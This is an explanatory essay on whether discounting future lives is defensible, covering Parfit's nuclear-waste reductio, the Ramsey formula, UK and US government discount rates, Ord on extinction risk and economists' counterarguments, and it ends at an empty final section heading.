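# Does discounting future lives make one death now outweigh a billion later? The argument against pure time preference

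## What does it mean to discount future lives?

Pure time preference, in welfare economics, means giving a person's well-being less weight only because it comes later. Some economists and governments include it in the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. When those costs include deaths, a later death then counts for less than an earlier one. These are usually statistical deaths, which analysts expect a policy to cause, though nobody can say who will die. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord and the economist Tyler Cowen reject pure time preference. Their best-known argument is a reductio ad absurdum, an attempt to refute a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it. They point out that at any constant positive rate, one death now eventually outweighs billions of deaths in the far future. Parfit's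 example was nuclear waste that leaks and kills people long after its burial.

A discount rate compounds. At 5 percent a year, an effect one year away has 1/1.05, or about 95 percent, of the weight of the same effect now, and each further year divides the weight by 1.05 again. After 20 years the discount factor is 1/(1.05)^20, or about 0.38, so saving 100 people in 20 years counts the same as saving 38 people today. Economists call this exponential discounting because the rate is the same every year. The factor never reaches zero, but at 5 percent it halves roughly every 14 years, and after a century it is less than 1 percent.

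### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

Whether a 5 percent discount rate is reasonable depends on what the planner applies it to. The philosopher John Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, argued that economists and philosophers mostly mean different things by discounting. Economists typically discount commodities, meaning things people buy and sell, as well as things like street lighting for which one can estimate what people would pay. Philosophers think of discounting well-being. A planner can consistently discount commodities without discounting well-being. One reason to do so is that later people will probably be richer, and an extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

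Broome explains why economists work with commodities rather than measuring wellbeing directly. The direct way to judge a policy would be to draw a grid with a row for each person and a column for each date, fill in how well off each person is at each date, and add it all up. Pure time preference would mean counting the later columns for less. Nobody can fill in such a grid, so economists use market prices instead. Suppose an hour's labour earns $10 and a bottle of wine costs $5. Everyone who trades at those prices values two bottles and one hour equally at the margin, so a project that turns an hour of work into three bottles is worthwhile if the people who do the work also get the wine. If one group works unpaid and another drinks the wine, the prices don't show whether the drinkers gain more than the workers lose.

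The people who pay for very long-lived public projects die before most of the benefits arrive. An interest rate is the price of goods now relative to goods later, so it cannot by itself determine how much a future stranger's well-being should count compared with ours.

The standard tool for keeping the two kinds of discounting apart is the Ramsey formula, which takes its name from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

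r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption (goods or money), δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1, someone with twice the consumption gets half as much well-being from an extra pound. With δ = 1 percent, η = 1 and g = 2 percent, r is 1 + (1 × 2) = 3 percent.

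One can see where the formula comes from in the framework that the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out. A planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each time t, multiplies the total by a weight Δ(t), and sums over all times:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive, c(t) is consumption per person, and u turns consumption into well-being. The discount factor for consumption is the most consumption people today should give up so that people at time t have one more unit. It shrinks because Δ(t) falls at the rate δ and the well-being from an extra unit falls at the rate ηg, so r = δ + ηg.

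Over 35 years, the same 2 percent growth doubles consumption, so an extra pound does half as much good. Pure time preference of 1 percent then multiplies the value of that good by about 0.71. Together they reduce the pound's value to about 0.35 of what it is today, which is almost the same as discounting at 3 percent a year. The small difference comes from adding the rates instead of compounding them.

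For a death 35 years away, only the factor of 0.71 seems relevant. Losing one's life is no smaller a loss when one's contemporaries are well off, so there is no obvious reason to apply the halving. That leaves δ, which is the only target of the reductio.

Greaves notes that Δ(t) may equal 1 at every date, so including it in the equation does not commit anyone to pure time preference. She also notes that the standard discussion takes population size as given, which leaves open how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

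Another reason to give later well-being less weight is that humanity may not survive to enjoy it. Economists often include this risk in the same number. Extinction discounting adjusts for probability, so someone who sets δ at zero can consistently accept it.

### Where the value of δ comes from

Objections to pure time preference are older than the formula. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when a person exists cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. He allowed one exception, because effects on posterity are less certain and there may be no posterity at all. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that our "telescopic faculty" is defective, so future pleasures look smaller to us. Ramsey, in his 1928 paper on saving, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible"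 and attributed it to weak imagination.

Sidgwick objects that discounting is not impartial between people. Pigou and Ramsey add that impatience is a kind of mistake, a criticism that applies most strongly to someone who neglects their own old age. It is less clear that a government which favours the living over the unborn is failing to imagine the future. It might just be partial, in which case the objection to it must be Sidgwick's.

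Ramsey nonetheless included a discount rate in some of his calculations. Broome cites this to show that economists who include δ in a model don't necessarily approve of pure discounting, since they can set δ to zero. He guessed in 1994 that more economists opposed pure discounting than favoured it. He named Robert Solow as a firm opponent and said that Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal had argued for it at length.

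One way to choose δ is to treat it as an ethical judgement and argue for a value. The other is to look at how people save and what investments earn, and choose δ so that the formula reproduces the observed returns. The best-known clash between the two methods came in climate economics. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the UK government in 2006, used the ethical method and set δ at 0.1 percent. That figure accounted only for the chance of extinction, so his pure time preference in the strict sense was zero. William Nordhaus, whose DICE model compares the costs of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, used the observational method and set δ at 1.5 percent in the version of that period. He went on to criticise near-zero rates at length, and researchers later surveyed other experts for their own figures.

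Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about the rest of the formula. Stern used η = 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, which gives a consumption discount rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus used η = 2 and growth of 2 percent, which gives 5.5 percent. If those rates stay constant, climate damage a century from now keeps about 25 percent of its weight on Stern's figures and about 0.5 percent on Nordhaus's, a gap of about fifty times. The difference in δ alone accounts for only a factor of four (90 percent against 23 percent), so most of the disagreement over climate damage was about growth and η. Stern and Nordhaus were much closer on the weight of a future death as such than their headline rates suggest, although a fourfold difference is still large.

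The observational method cannot determine δ from market returns alone. If the return on capital is 5.5 percent and growth is 2 percent, then δ could be 1.5 percent with η = 2, 3.5 percent with η = 1, or 0 with η = 2.75. Anyone using the method has to set η first, and that choice is partly ethical too, because η also determines how much a gain to the poor counts relative to a gain to the rich.

### What governments do with future deaths

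The UK Treasury publishes its sums. In the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending, the standard rate was for many years 3.5 percent. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplementary guidance of February 2026, breaks this down into 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 2 percent for the wealth effect, which is the ηg of the Ramsey formula. For effects on health and life, officials were to leave out the wealth effect and use 1.5 percent, on the ground that an extra year of life does not yield less well-being as incomes rise. This is Broome's distinction in administrative form, and it makes a large difference. An effect 60 years away kept 44 percent of its weight at the health rate and 15 percent at the standard one. (Both rates step down after year 30 because the Treasury is unsure of the inputs so far ahead, so British practice was never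 strictly exponential.)

Only a third of that 1.5 percent is pure time preference. On its own, a constant δ of 0.5 percent would give a death a century away about 61 percent of the weight of a death today. The catastrophe component is harder to interpret because it covers a good deal more than the risk of extinction. HM Treasury describes it as an allowance for disruptions such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income.

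For projects that run beyond 50 years, the February guidance also required a second calculation without pure time preference (δ). HM Treasury gave Stern's reason, that pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a decision irreversibly moves wealth from the future to the present. The difference between the two results was meant to estimate how much of that transfer was due to pure time preference. The second calculation still discounted the future, at a rate that began at 3 percent and fell to 0.86 percent after 300 years, because it kept the wealth effect and the catastrophe allowance.

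In an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a standard rate of 3 percent, made up of 2 percent for time and 1 percent for risk. They advised keeping δ at 0.5 percent, but conceded that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce and that some accounts of welfare require zero. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, had urged zero in its submission, arguing that any higher figure favours present generations in a way that is "difficult to justify morally". Freeman and Groom also wanted to drop the calculation that leaves out δ. Instead, projects that affect later generations would report their undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people could debate fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the standard schedule with a full analysis of welfare.

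They also proposed abolishing the separate health rate. Analysts would convert health effects into money and discount the money at the ordinary rate, but the money value of health would rise over time. Freeman and Groom point out that if it rises by 2 percent a year, discounting at 3.5 percent gives nearly the same result as the old health rate of 1.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, a 3 percent rate would leave a net discount on health of about 1 percent.

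The government adopted the new headline rate that autumn. A parliamentary question in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 September, and the update log for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which officials keep current online, lists new text on discounting on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers cut the rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to reconsider the rate every five years. Those totals do not show whether the 1.5 percent health rate or the calculation without δ was kept in the October update, so both are best treated as the position of February 2026.

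In the United States, the discount rate has fallen and then risen again. Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version set rates of 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. In November 2023, OMB (2023) revised the circular, setting a default rate of 2 percent and a schedule for updating it every three years. OMB explained, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, that the method was almost the same as in 2003 and that newer data produced the lower rate. The change did not reflect a new view about future people. OMB derives the rate from returns on government debt, so it has no separate term for δ that a critic could ask OMB to remove.

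President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the earlier text, according to the advocacy group EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that OMB did so in February 2025, bringing back discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The restored 2003 circular directs agencies to discount future health effects at the same rate as other effects. It also lets them add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate when a rule has important consequences for later generations.

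| Guidance | Yearly rate | Weight of an effect 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| UK, health and life (February 2026) | 1.5% | 64% |
| UK, standard rate (February 2026) | 3.5% | 36% |
| UK, new headline rate (autumn 2026) | 3% | 41% |
| US, 2023 circular (revoked) | 2% | 55% |
| US, 2003 circular (reinstated 2025) | 3% and 7% | 41% and 13% |

The American percentages apply to the money value of the deaths a rule prevents. If an agency raises that value as incomes grow, the effective discount rate on a life is lower than the rate in the table.

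## How does the argument work, and is its arithmetic right?

Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), an abridged working paper, gives only ratios and doesn't mention nuclear waste. For example, at 5 percent a year, a gain or loss of welfare 200 years away has less than a thousandth of the weight of the same change next year. In the full version, *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit introduces deaths by imagining that radiation escapes and kills people. At 5 percent, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years.

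The version that most people quote came a year later. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how we should dispose of nuclear waste, some of which stays radioactive for thousands of years. He writes on page 357 that at a 5 percent discount rate, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years, so anyone who accepts the rate can treat later catastrophes as morally trivial. Appendix F repeats the example with 400 years instead of 500. Parfit adds there that he did not invent the case, since people had seriously proposed discounting future deaths when assessing waste disposal. In *Against the social discount rate*, Cowen and Parfit (1992) kept the 400-year figure and added a case that runs from the past to the present.

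### The premises

Parfit never numbers his steps, but the argument needs four:

1. A death t years from now counts for 1/(1+δ)^t of a death today, where δ is positive and the same every year.
2. Deaths add up, so a billion deaths on one date are a billion times as bad as one death on that date.
3. (1+δ)^t grows without limit. For any number of deaths, there is therefore a date after which that many deaths count for less than one death today.
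4. It is unacceptable to hold that one death today is worse than a billion deaths later, if the only difference apart from the numbers is the date.

The third step is mathematics, so anyone who wants to keep the first premise has to reject the second or the fourth.

Rejecting the second doesn't help much. Suppose a billion deaths at once are a thousand times worse than simple addition implies, perhaps because they destroy a civilisation. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one death today would still outweigh them if they were about 566 years away, instead of about 425. Any other finite multiple would also only change the date. To avoid this result, a defender of discounting would have to say that no number of single deaths could be as bad as a catastrophe, and then the discount rate would have no role in comparing the two.

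The remaining premise, the fourth, is a moral judgement. In Appendix F, Parfit applies it to acts as well as outcomes. If the discount rate were right, we would act less badly by killing a billion people in 400 years than by killing one person next year. He calls this conclusion "outrageous" and doesn't argue further for that verdict.

### Checking the numbers

The 500-year figure on page 357 is correct. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death now outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years, since 1.05^500 is about 39 billion. The 400-year figure is wrong, because 1.05^400 is only about 300 million. It takes about 425 years to reach a billion. Continuous compounding, which some economists use instead of yearly steps, gives about 485 million over 400 years, which is still too low. The mistake first appears in the 1983 paper and was still there in 1992.

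The 1981 and 1983 papers contain a second slip. In both, Parfit writes that a discount rate of 10 percent gives effects next year more than ten times the weight of effects two decades away. The true ratio is less than seven, and it takes about 24 years to reach a factor of ten.

Neither error damages the argument, because it doesn't depend on a particular number or date. Someone who finds it outrageous to rank one death above a billion will hardly be reassured that the correct number after 400 years is 300 million. The third premise only requires that some date exists, and the waste will still be radioactive 25 years later, when the number reaches about a billion.

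A more serious concern is that 5 percent may be too high to be a fair test. Parfit chose it because it was in common use, and he was criticizing economists who applied such rates to well-being itself. But a rate that high usually reflects mostly growth or the return on capital, and economists defend lower values of δ. The table shows, for several rates, how long the delay must be before one death today outweighs a million or a billion later deaths.

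| Pure time preference per year | A million deaths | A billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Parfit's example) | 280 years | 425 years |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 930 years | 1,390 years |
| 1% | 1,390 years | 2,080 years |
| 0.5% (UK Treasury) | 2,770 years | 4,160 years |
| 0.1% | 13,820 years | 20,730 years |

A lower rate only postpones the result. Dividing the rate by ten makes the wait roughly ten times longer, and plutonium-239, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, outlasts every delay in the table. But using 0.5 percent for decisions about the next hundred years has no outrageous implications, since deaths at the end of that period still keep more than half their weight. The outrageous implications come from claiming that the same rate holds however far ahead we look.

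### Running the case backwards

The fourth premise may seem less certain than it is because it is hard to care about people 2,000 years from now. Cowen and Parfit therefore ask readers to imagine being the distant victim, who has just turned 21 and learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Someone in Cleopatra's time who discounted future well-being could have approved of the exchange.

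This holds even at low discount rates. Cleopatra died in 30 BC, a little over 2,050 years ago. At 1 percent a year, a unit of well-being in her day would count for about 760 million times as much as one today. If we spread the value of a seventy-year life evenly over its length, about three seconds of Cleopatra's life would have been worth as much as your whole life.

Giving What We Can's *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* (2013), a post about a report that its author wrote with Ord, similarly argues that a discount rate of 1 percent a year would make Tutankhamun more important than all 7 billion people alive in 2013. This is correct but understated. Over the roughly 3,300 years since his death, that rate would make his life count for more than 200 trillion lives in 2013.

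The Tutankhamun example is about how important he is in absolute terms. An economist could reply that a discount rate is only a tool for weighing the future from the present and has no bearing on how we now rank the dead. That reply doesn't work against the Cleopatra example, which is about what a planner in ancient Egypt should have chosen when looking forward with the same tool. If it is reasonable for us to discount people 2,000 years ahead at 1 percent, it was reasonable for the Egyptians to discount us at that rate.

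### A route without the reductio

Some people distrust any argument that ends in a conclusion about a billion deaths. Cowen's companion chapter in the same 1992 volume, *Consequentialism Implies a Zero Rate of Intergenerational Discount*, avoids such conclusions. It derives a zero rate from four axioms, which are general conditions on how to rank outcomes. Cowen wrote it for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Someone who thinks we simply owe more to our contemporaries could accept the derivation and still favour them.

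A simpler argument reaches a zero rate of pure time preference from a single axiom, without an example involving a catastrophe. Suppose Ann lives in the twentieth century with a well-being of 10, and Ben lives in the twenty-first with a well-being of 5. In a second history they swap centuries, and each has as good a life as before. The axiom, which seems right, is that if two histories are equally good for everyone, neither is better overall. If well-being in the later century has weight Δ, the first history is worth 10 + 5Δ and the second 5 + 10Δ. These are equal only when Δ = 1, which means no discounting.

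The swap is a thought experiment, and Parfit's own view of identity doesn't rule it out. He argues that anyone conceived more than a month earlier or later than they were would in fact have been a different person, so one might object that Ann couldn't have lived in another century. But he presents this as a fact about human reproduction and doesn't claim that it is necessarily true.

### Counting the other reasons separately

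Even if pure time preference is mistaken, planners may have other reasons to give a death in 500 years less weight than a death next year, and a discount rate might be a convenient way to combine them. In the second half of his strategy, Parfit takes these reasons one at a time and asks what each supports. He considers six, including appeals to democracy, opportunity costs and excessive sacrifice. The two that come up most often are that later effects are less likely and that later people will be richer.

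Parfit thinks the argument from probability rests on confusing two questions: whether predictions about the further future are less likely to be correct, as they often are, and whether a correct prediction matters less because it concerns the further future. He imagines an optimist who expects that within four centuries somebody will find a defence against radiation or a cure for its effects. If this makes deaths from a leak in 400 years a billion times less likely than deaths from a leak next year, we can almost ignore the later leak, because deaths that never occur don't matter. But the optimist's claim is about medicine, and if it is false, all the later deaths count in full.

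Suppose instead that a leak in 400 years has a one-in-ten chance of killing a million people. That is 100,000 expected deaths. If an analyst then discounts them at 5 percent a year, they count for about 0.0003 of a death today. The expected deaths already account for the uncertainty, so uncertainty can't justify the discount.

Parfit also points out that probability doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year, and that some predictions become more likely to be true the further ahead they apply. For example, a steel canister of buried waste is much more likely to have corroded through after 900 years than after nine. A planner who uses a constant discount rate to stand for uncertainty will wrongly treat a leak as less likely after 900 years than after nine.

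He is more sympathetic to the argument that our successors will be richer, and accepts two reasons for discounting what we leave them. Extra money does less for people who already have plenty. Even when two benefits are equally large, one may think it more important to benefit the worse-off person. Both reasons depend on how well off people are, and the date is only a rough guide to that. If some later people are poorer than we are, the same reasons support giving their gains more weight than our own.

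The first of these reasons concerns money, so it has little bearing on deaths. The second would apply to deaths only if a death mattered less when the person was well-off. In that case we should also discount the deaths of rich people today, and hardly anyone thinks a safety regulator should do that. Someone with a longer and better life ahead also loses more by dying, which is a reason to give their death more weight.

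### Distance in space

Parfit compares time with space to show how odd it is to let the date stand in for other things. Suppose I shoot an arrow into a distant wood and it wounds someone. If I should have known that a person might be there, I am guilty of gross negligence, and I can't excuse myself by saying that the victim was far away or that I couldn't tell who it would be. He thinks the same holds if I leave broken glass in the undergrowth and it cuts a child a hundred years later.

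Distance in space also correlates with things that matter morally. Our families usually live in the same building as we do, and most of our fellow citizens live closer than most foreigners. Yet nobody proposes a discount rate for each yard of distance. At 1 percent per yard, one death here would outweigh about 40 million deaths a mile away.

The comparison works well against anyone who defends discounting by pointing to such correlations. It is less effective against someone who simply holds that time is different from space. Parfit identifies one real difference: our choices affect who will exist in the future but not who already exists far away. This raises a hard problem about whether we can wrong people who would never have been born if we had acted otherwise. But this difference doesn't support a yearly discount rate, because once a policy has changed who is born, the victims in 500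 years depend on it for their existence no more than the victims in 200 years do.

### Ord and the chance of extinction

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about the risk of human extinction and other permanent disasters. In Appendix A, he applies this method of separating the reasons to humanity's survival. He begins with the growth term of the Ramsey formula, which is meant for money and the things money buys. If humanity survives, later people get their entire lives, rather than a little extra income on top of a high one. Ord concludes that the growth term doesn't apply to survival, however rich those people may be.

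Ord sets δ at zero and says that philosophers almost unanimously reject a positive value. Giving What We Can listed several reasons for this view in the 2013 post. Time preference resembles racism and sexism in making some people's interests count for less on arbitrary grounds. The rates at which people discount their own future pleasures vary greatly with the design of the experiment, and how someone spreads pleasures over their own life is a poor guide to trade-offs between different people. People surveyed explicitly about benefits to others give much lower rates. This last point is weaker than the others because a lower rate need not be zero, and a survey can't show whether the respondents are right.

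Ord still accepts discounting for the risk of extinction, at a yearly rate he calls the catastrophe rate. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, likewise defends a positive discount rate on well-being that is based on probability, and expects it to be lower than most rates that economists infer from behaviour. An extinction discount differs from pure time preference because it would disappear if we somehow learned that the future people were certain to exist, whereas a pure time preference of 1 percent would remain unchanged.

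Ord insists that the catastrophe rate changes over time, which matters a great deal over long periods. Stern's 0.1 percent a year is also a discount for extinction risk, but Stern held it fixed. That rate implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which seems reasonable, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. It also gives humanity an expected future of only about 1,000 years. Ord is more pessimistic than Stern about the near term. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, equivalent to 0.18 percent a year, but he thinks the risk could fall a long way if humanity gets through the present period.

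Nobody knows whether the annual risk will fall, so Ord argues that for the very long run we should discount roughly as if we lived in the safest world we find plausible. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk stays at 0.1 percent a year for ever or that it is zero from now on. The probability of surviving 10,000 years is then about one half, and nearly all of it comes from the safe case. A constant risk of 0.007 percent a year would give the same probability.

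People can also change the catastrophe rate, unlike an ordinary discount rate. If the yearly risk is constant, halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent lengthens the expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. Halving it again adds 2,000 years, twice as much as the first halving. Ord points out that work on reducing risk can therefore bring increasing returns, which an analyst who treats the rate as given will miss.

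*The discount rate is not zero* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the idea that the risk will fall so far. It predicts that old threats will linger, new technologies will create more, and dangerous tools will become cheaper and easier to get. Assuming a long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it estimates that humanity has about 8,200 years left, with about a trillion people still to be born. A reply in the comments lists ways in which a technologically mature civilisation could become almost immune to catastrophe, such as settlements in space and treaties that machines enforce. The reply adds that the essay's estimate holds only if we are more than 99 percent sure that no such stable state will arise.

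The reply seems right about the mathematics, since even a modest chance of lasting safety accounts for most of the expected number of future people. That chance is very hard to estimate. But the dispute is about how many future people there will be. The essay accepts Parfit's view that a person's welfare is worth the same whenever they live.

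## How have economists answered?

### A rate meant for goods

Many economists would say that Parfit criticized the wrong rate, because a rate of 5 percent is meant for goods, not lives. But agencies often put a money value on a statistical death and then discount the money. In an example from Sunstein and Rowell (2007), if a life is worth $8 million and the discount rate is 10 percent, saving a life a century from now justifies spending only $581 today.

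That calculation assumes that a life will still be worth $8 million in a hundred years. Richer people will pay more to avoid a risk of death, so the figure ought to rise with income. If r is 3 percent and both consumption and the money value of a life grow by 2 percent a year, the net discount rate on lives is about 1 percent, calculated the same way as the British review's rate for health effects. The $8 million grows to $58 million after a century, which is worth about $3 million today. If the value stayed at $8 million, it would be worth about $416,000 today.

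The remaining 1 percent is δ. The money value of a death is the well-being it destroys divided by the well-being an extra dollar brings. If a death destroys the same amount of well-being at every date, and the well-being from an extra dollar falls at the rate ηg, the money value of a death rises at the rate ηg. Subtracting ηg from r = δ + ηg leaves δ. In the example η is 1, so ηg equals the growth rate. If η were 2, r would be 5 percent, and an agency that raised the value of a life only in line with income would discount lives at about 3 percent, three times δ.

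So the answer succeeds against the figure of 5 percent but leaves a smaller rate, which only postpones Parfit's result.

It also assumes that the victims share in the growth. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, warn that the value of a statistical life depends on income, so analysts must also show how costs and benefits fall on different populations. If incomes in some region stay flat for a century, so does the money value of a death there, but an analyst who uses the average growth rate will still discount those deaths at the full 3 percent. Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, objects to this kind of reasoning as an ecological fallacy, which treats a group's average as if it described each member.

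### Market returns

Some economists defend using the market rate for lives as well as goods. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi argues that agencies should discount all of a policy's effects exponentially at a riskless rate of return, and that special rates for later generations produce anomalies. Millner and Heal (2021) explain the appeal of market rates in *Choosing the Future*. In a perfect market, people trade until everyone would give up the same amount later for a little more now. The interest rate reflects both that shared valuation and what the money could have earned elsewhere.

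Someone who bases the discount rate on market returns could still end up with a low rate, because different investments earn different returns. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, recalls that the US government adopted a 10 percent discount rate after a 1972 study of corporate returns and cut it to 7 percent after another study in 1992. Yet short-term Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, returned an average of 1 percent after inflation between 1889 and 1978. A benefit fifty years away keeps less than 1 percent of its weight at the 10 percent rate and 61 percent at the 1 percent rate.

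Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, makes the deeper objection that nobody can invest well-being at interest as they invest dollars. In Parfit's example, a policy may cause genetic deformities, and we intend to pay each affected child a fixed sum. At a return of 5 percent a year, we could cover a payment of $1 million in fifty years by setting aside about $87,000 now. Later deformities are therefore cheaper to compensate, but they are no less bad for the children. And if we know that we won't pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant.

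Opportunity costs matter when a planner has several ways to help later people. Greaves notes that a project can be better than consuming the money today and still be worse than some other investment. A planner who finds a better investment should choose it, but can do so while counting everyone's well-being equally.

### The Keeler-Cretin paradox

Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, argue for discounting costs and lives at the same rate. They show that if an analyst discounts costs but not lives, postponing a life-saving programme always makes it more cost-effective, as long as the ability to save lives doesn't decline too quickly.

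Suppose a vaccination programme costs £1 million and saves ten people. If it starts a year later, it still saves ten people, but its cost discounted at 5 percent is about £952,000, so the cost per life falls from £100,000 to about £95,200. The same comparison favours waiting every year, so nobody ever gets vaccinated. If the analyst also discounts lives at 5 percent, the ten later lives count as 9.52 and the advantage of waiting disappears.

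The proviso matters because nurses' wages rise with incomes, and health services tend to use up the cheapest ways of saving lives first. If the cost of saving a life rises by 5 percent a year, there is nothing to gain from waiting.

If waiting would save more people, it isn't obviously wrong to wait. A charity that was certain it could save twenty people in about fourteen years, instead of ten today, would have a serious reason to invest its money. But it would be absurd never to spend it. The absurdity arises because there is no last date for spending, so every date looks worse than the next. The charity therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting, but this doesn't show that twenty later deaths are no worse than ten now. Discounting lives at 5 percent removes the paradox, but it also makes one death now outweigh a billion later.

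### Citizens and their impatience

Another defence of market rates appeals to democracy. If interest rates show how much people are willing to give up for the future, perhaps an elected government should respect that. Parfit replies that this treats two questions as one: whether a community is justified in caring less about later people, and whether its government should overrule it if it does. A democrat may answer no to the second question without answering the first. Most voters might support an aggressive war without caring about the foreigners it kills, but this wouldn't show that they were right not to care.

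Future people also have no say in the market. Cowen suggests that if they could bid on today's policies, they would bid for more concern about the future. He admits that we can't use this thought experiment to find the right discount rate, because we would already need one to work out how much money the bidders had.

Citizens may not want a constant rate either. Resources for the Future's *Discounting Human Lives* describes a survey that asked 2,600 people to choose between a programme that saves lives immediately and one that saves lives in 5 to 100 years. Researchers could use the answers to infer how many later lives people treat as equal to one now. In another questionnaire study, which Arrow cites, respondents gave returns a hundred years away very little more weight than returns two hundred years away. Even a constant rate of 1 percent would make the nearer returns count 2.7 times as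 much, so a government that followed those respondents would not use a constant rate.

Much of the behavioural evidence concerns people's impatience about their own lives. Someone may want a steak dinner tonight rather than next week, or put off a visit to the dentist. Cowen doubts that this tells us anything about people who don't yet exist, since they aren't waiting impatiently to be born. He also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return millions of years later, having hardly aged. A planner who discounted by the calendar would see almost no reason to give them enough fuel to land safely.

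Arrow observes that we save partly for our heirs, so in effect we do discount other people's welfare. This fairly describes how families behave. But Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern deny that impatience in our own decisions could justify discriminating between people because some are born decades later (*Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, 2020).

### Does a zero rate demand too much?

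Arrow found it reasonable to require equal treatment of all generations, but he rejected a zero rate because of how much it would make people save. His calculation uses a simple model from Ramsey's 1928 paper, in which each unit of capital produces α units of output a year, for ever, and people either consume the output or add it to capital. With δ = 0, the return on capital, α, equals ηg under the best plan, so consumption grows at g = α/η. Capital must grow at the same rate, which requires saving a share g/α = 1/η of income.

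The return on capital cancels out, so the answer depends only on η. Arrow drew on estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which imply that people should save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation and tentatively proposed a δ of about 1 percent.

However, a pure time preference of 1 percent doesn't lower the optimal share very much. With pure time preference at rate δ, the share in the same model becomes (1 − δ/α)/η. If capital returns 5 percent (α) and η is 1.5, a δ of 1 percent lowers the share from 67 percent to 53 percent. Lowering it to 25 percent would take a δ of about 3.1 percent, far more than Arrow wanted.

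Other economists change different parts of the model. Greaves reports that some conclude η must be higher than Arrow assumed. An η of 4 would bring saving down to 25 percent with no pure time preference, but it would also mean that an extra pound does only a sixteenth as much good for someone twice as rich. Others point to technical progress, which Arrow's model leaves out. If later people will be richer even without our saving, we have less reason to save for them.

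Nordhaus made a similar complaint in his 2007 review of Stern's report. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently reduce consumption by 0.1 percent from 2200 unless we acted now. Rendall quotes his result that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year now to prevent it from falling from $130,000 to $129,870 two centuries later.

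One can reconstruct the calculation from Stern's figures. With η at 1, only the percentage loss matters, so a rich person who loses $130 out of $130,000 suffers as much as a poorer one who loses $10 out of $10,000. With δ at 0.1 percent a year, an endless series of equal percentage losses, one each year, is as bad as 1,000 undiscounted losses if it starts now, and about 820 if it starts in 200 years. If each loss is 0.1 percent of consumption, 820 of them are as bad as a 56 percent cut in consumption for one year.

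Raising δ to 1.5 percent, Nordhaus's own value, reduces the justified sacrifice from $5,600 to about $33. But raising η to 2, also his value, while leaving δ at 0.1 percent reduces it to about $45. The wrinkle therefore counts at least as much against Stern's η as against his near-zero δ. According to Rendall, Dasgupta likewise thought the remedy was to give more weight to equality.

Neither change sets a limit on sacrifice, however. Rendall imagines that people have shrunk to five inches tall by 2200, so the earth can support many more of them. At a discount rate of 4 percent, $130 in 200 years is worth about five cents today. With enough people, five cents each adds up to the sacrifice that Nordhaus thought absurd, even if the wrinkle lasts only one year. Rendall puts the threshold at 108,000 times today's population, based on a sacrifice of $5,400. Using Nordhaus's $5,600 would raise it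 to about 110,000 times. A higher η would only move the threshold.

Presumably Arrow and Nordhaus meant that nobody has to make such sacrifices, however many rich people would gain a little. Parfit thinks that anyone who believes this should say directly that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones. A discount rate is a poor substitute for that principle. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. Even if both required the same sacrifice from us, discounting could lead us to prevent the minor one.

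The direct principle also explains why Nordhaus's wrinkle differs from Parfit's buried waste. The wrinkle's victims lose a thousandth of a large income, whereas the waste's victims die. Rendall would allow us to refuse to sacrifice ourselves for people who will be much better off than we are anyway, but not to ignore even a 1 percent chance that climate change will leave later people much worse off.

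### Adding up an endless future

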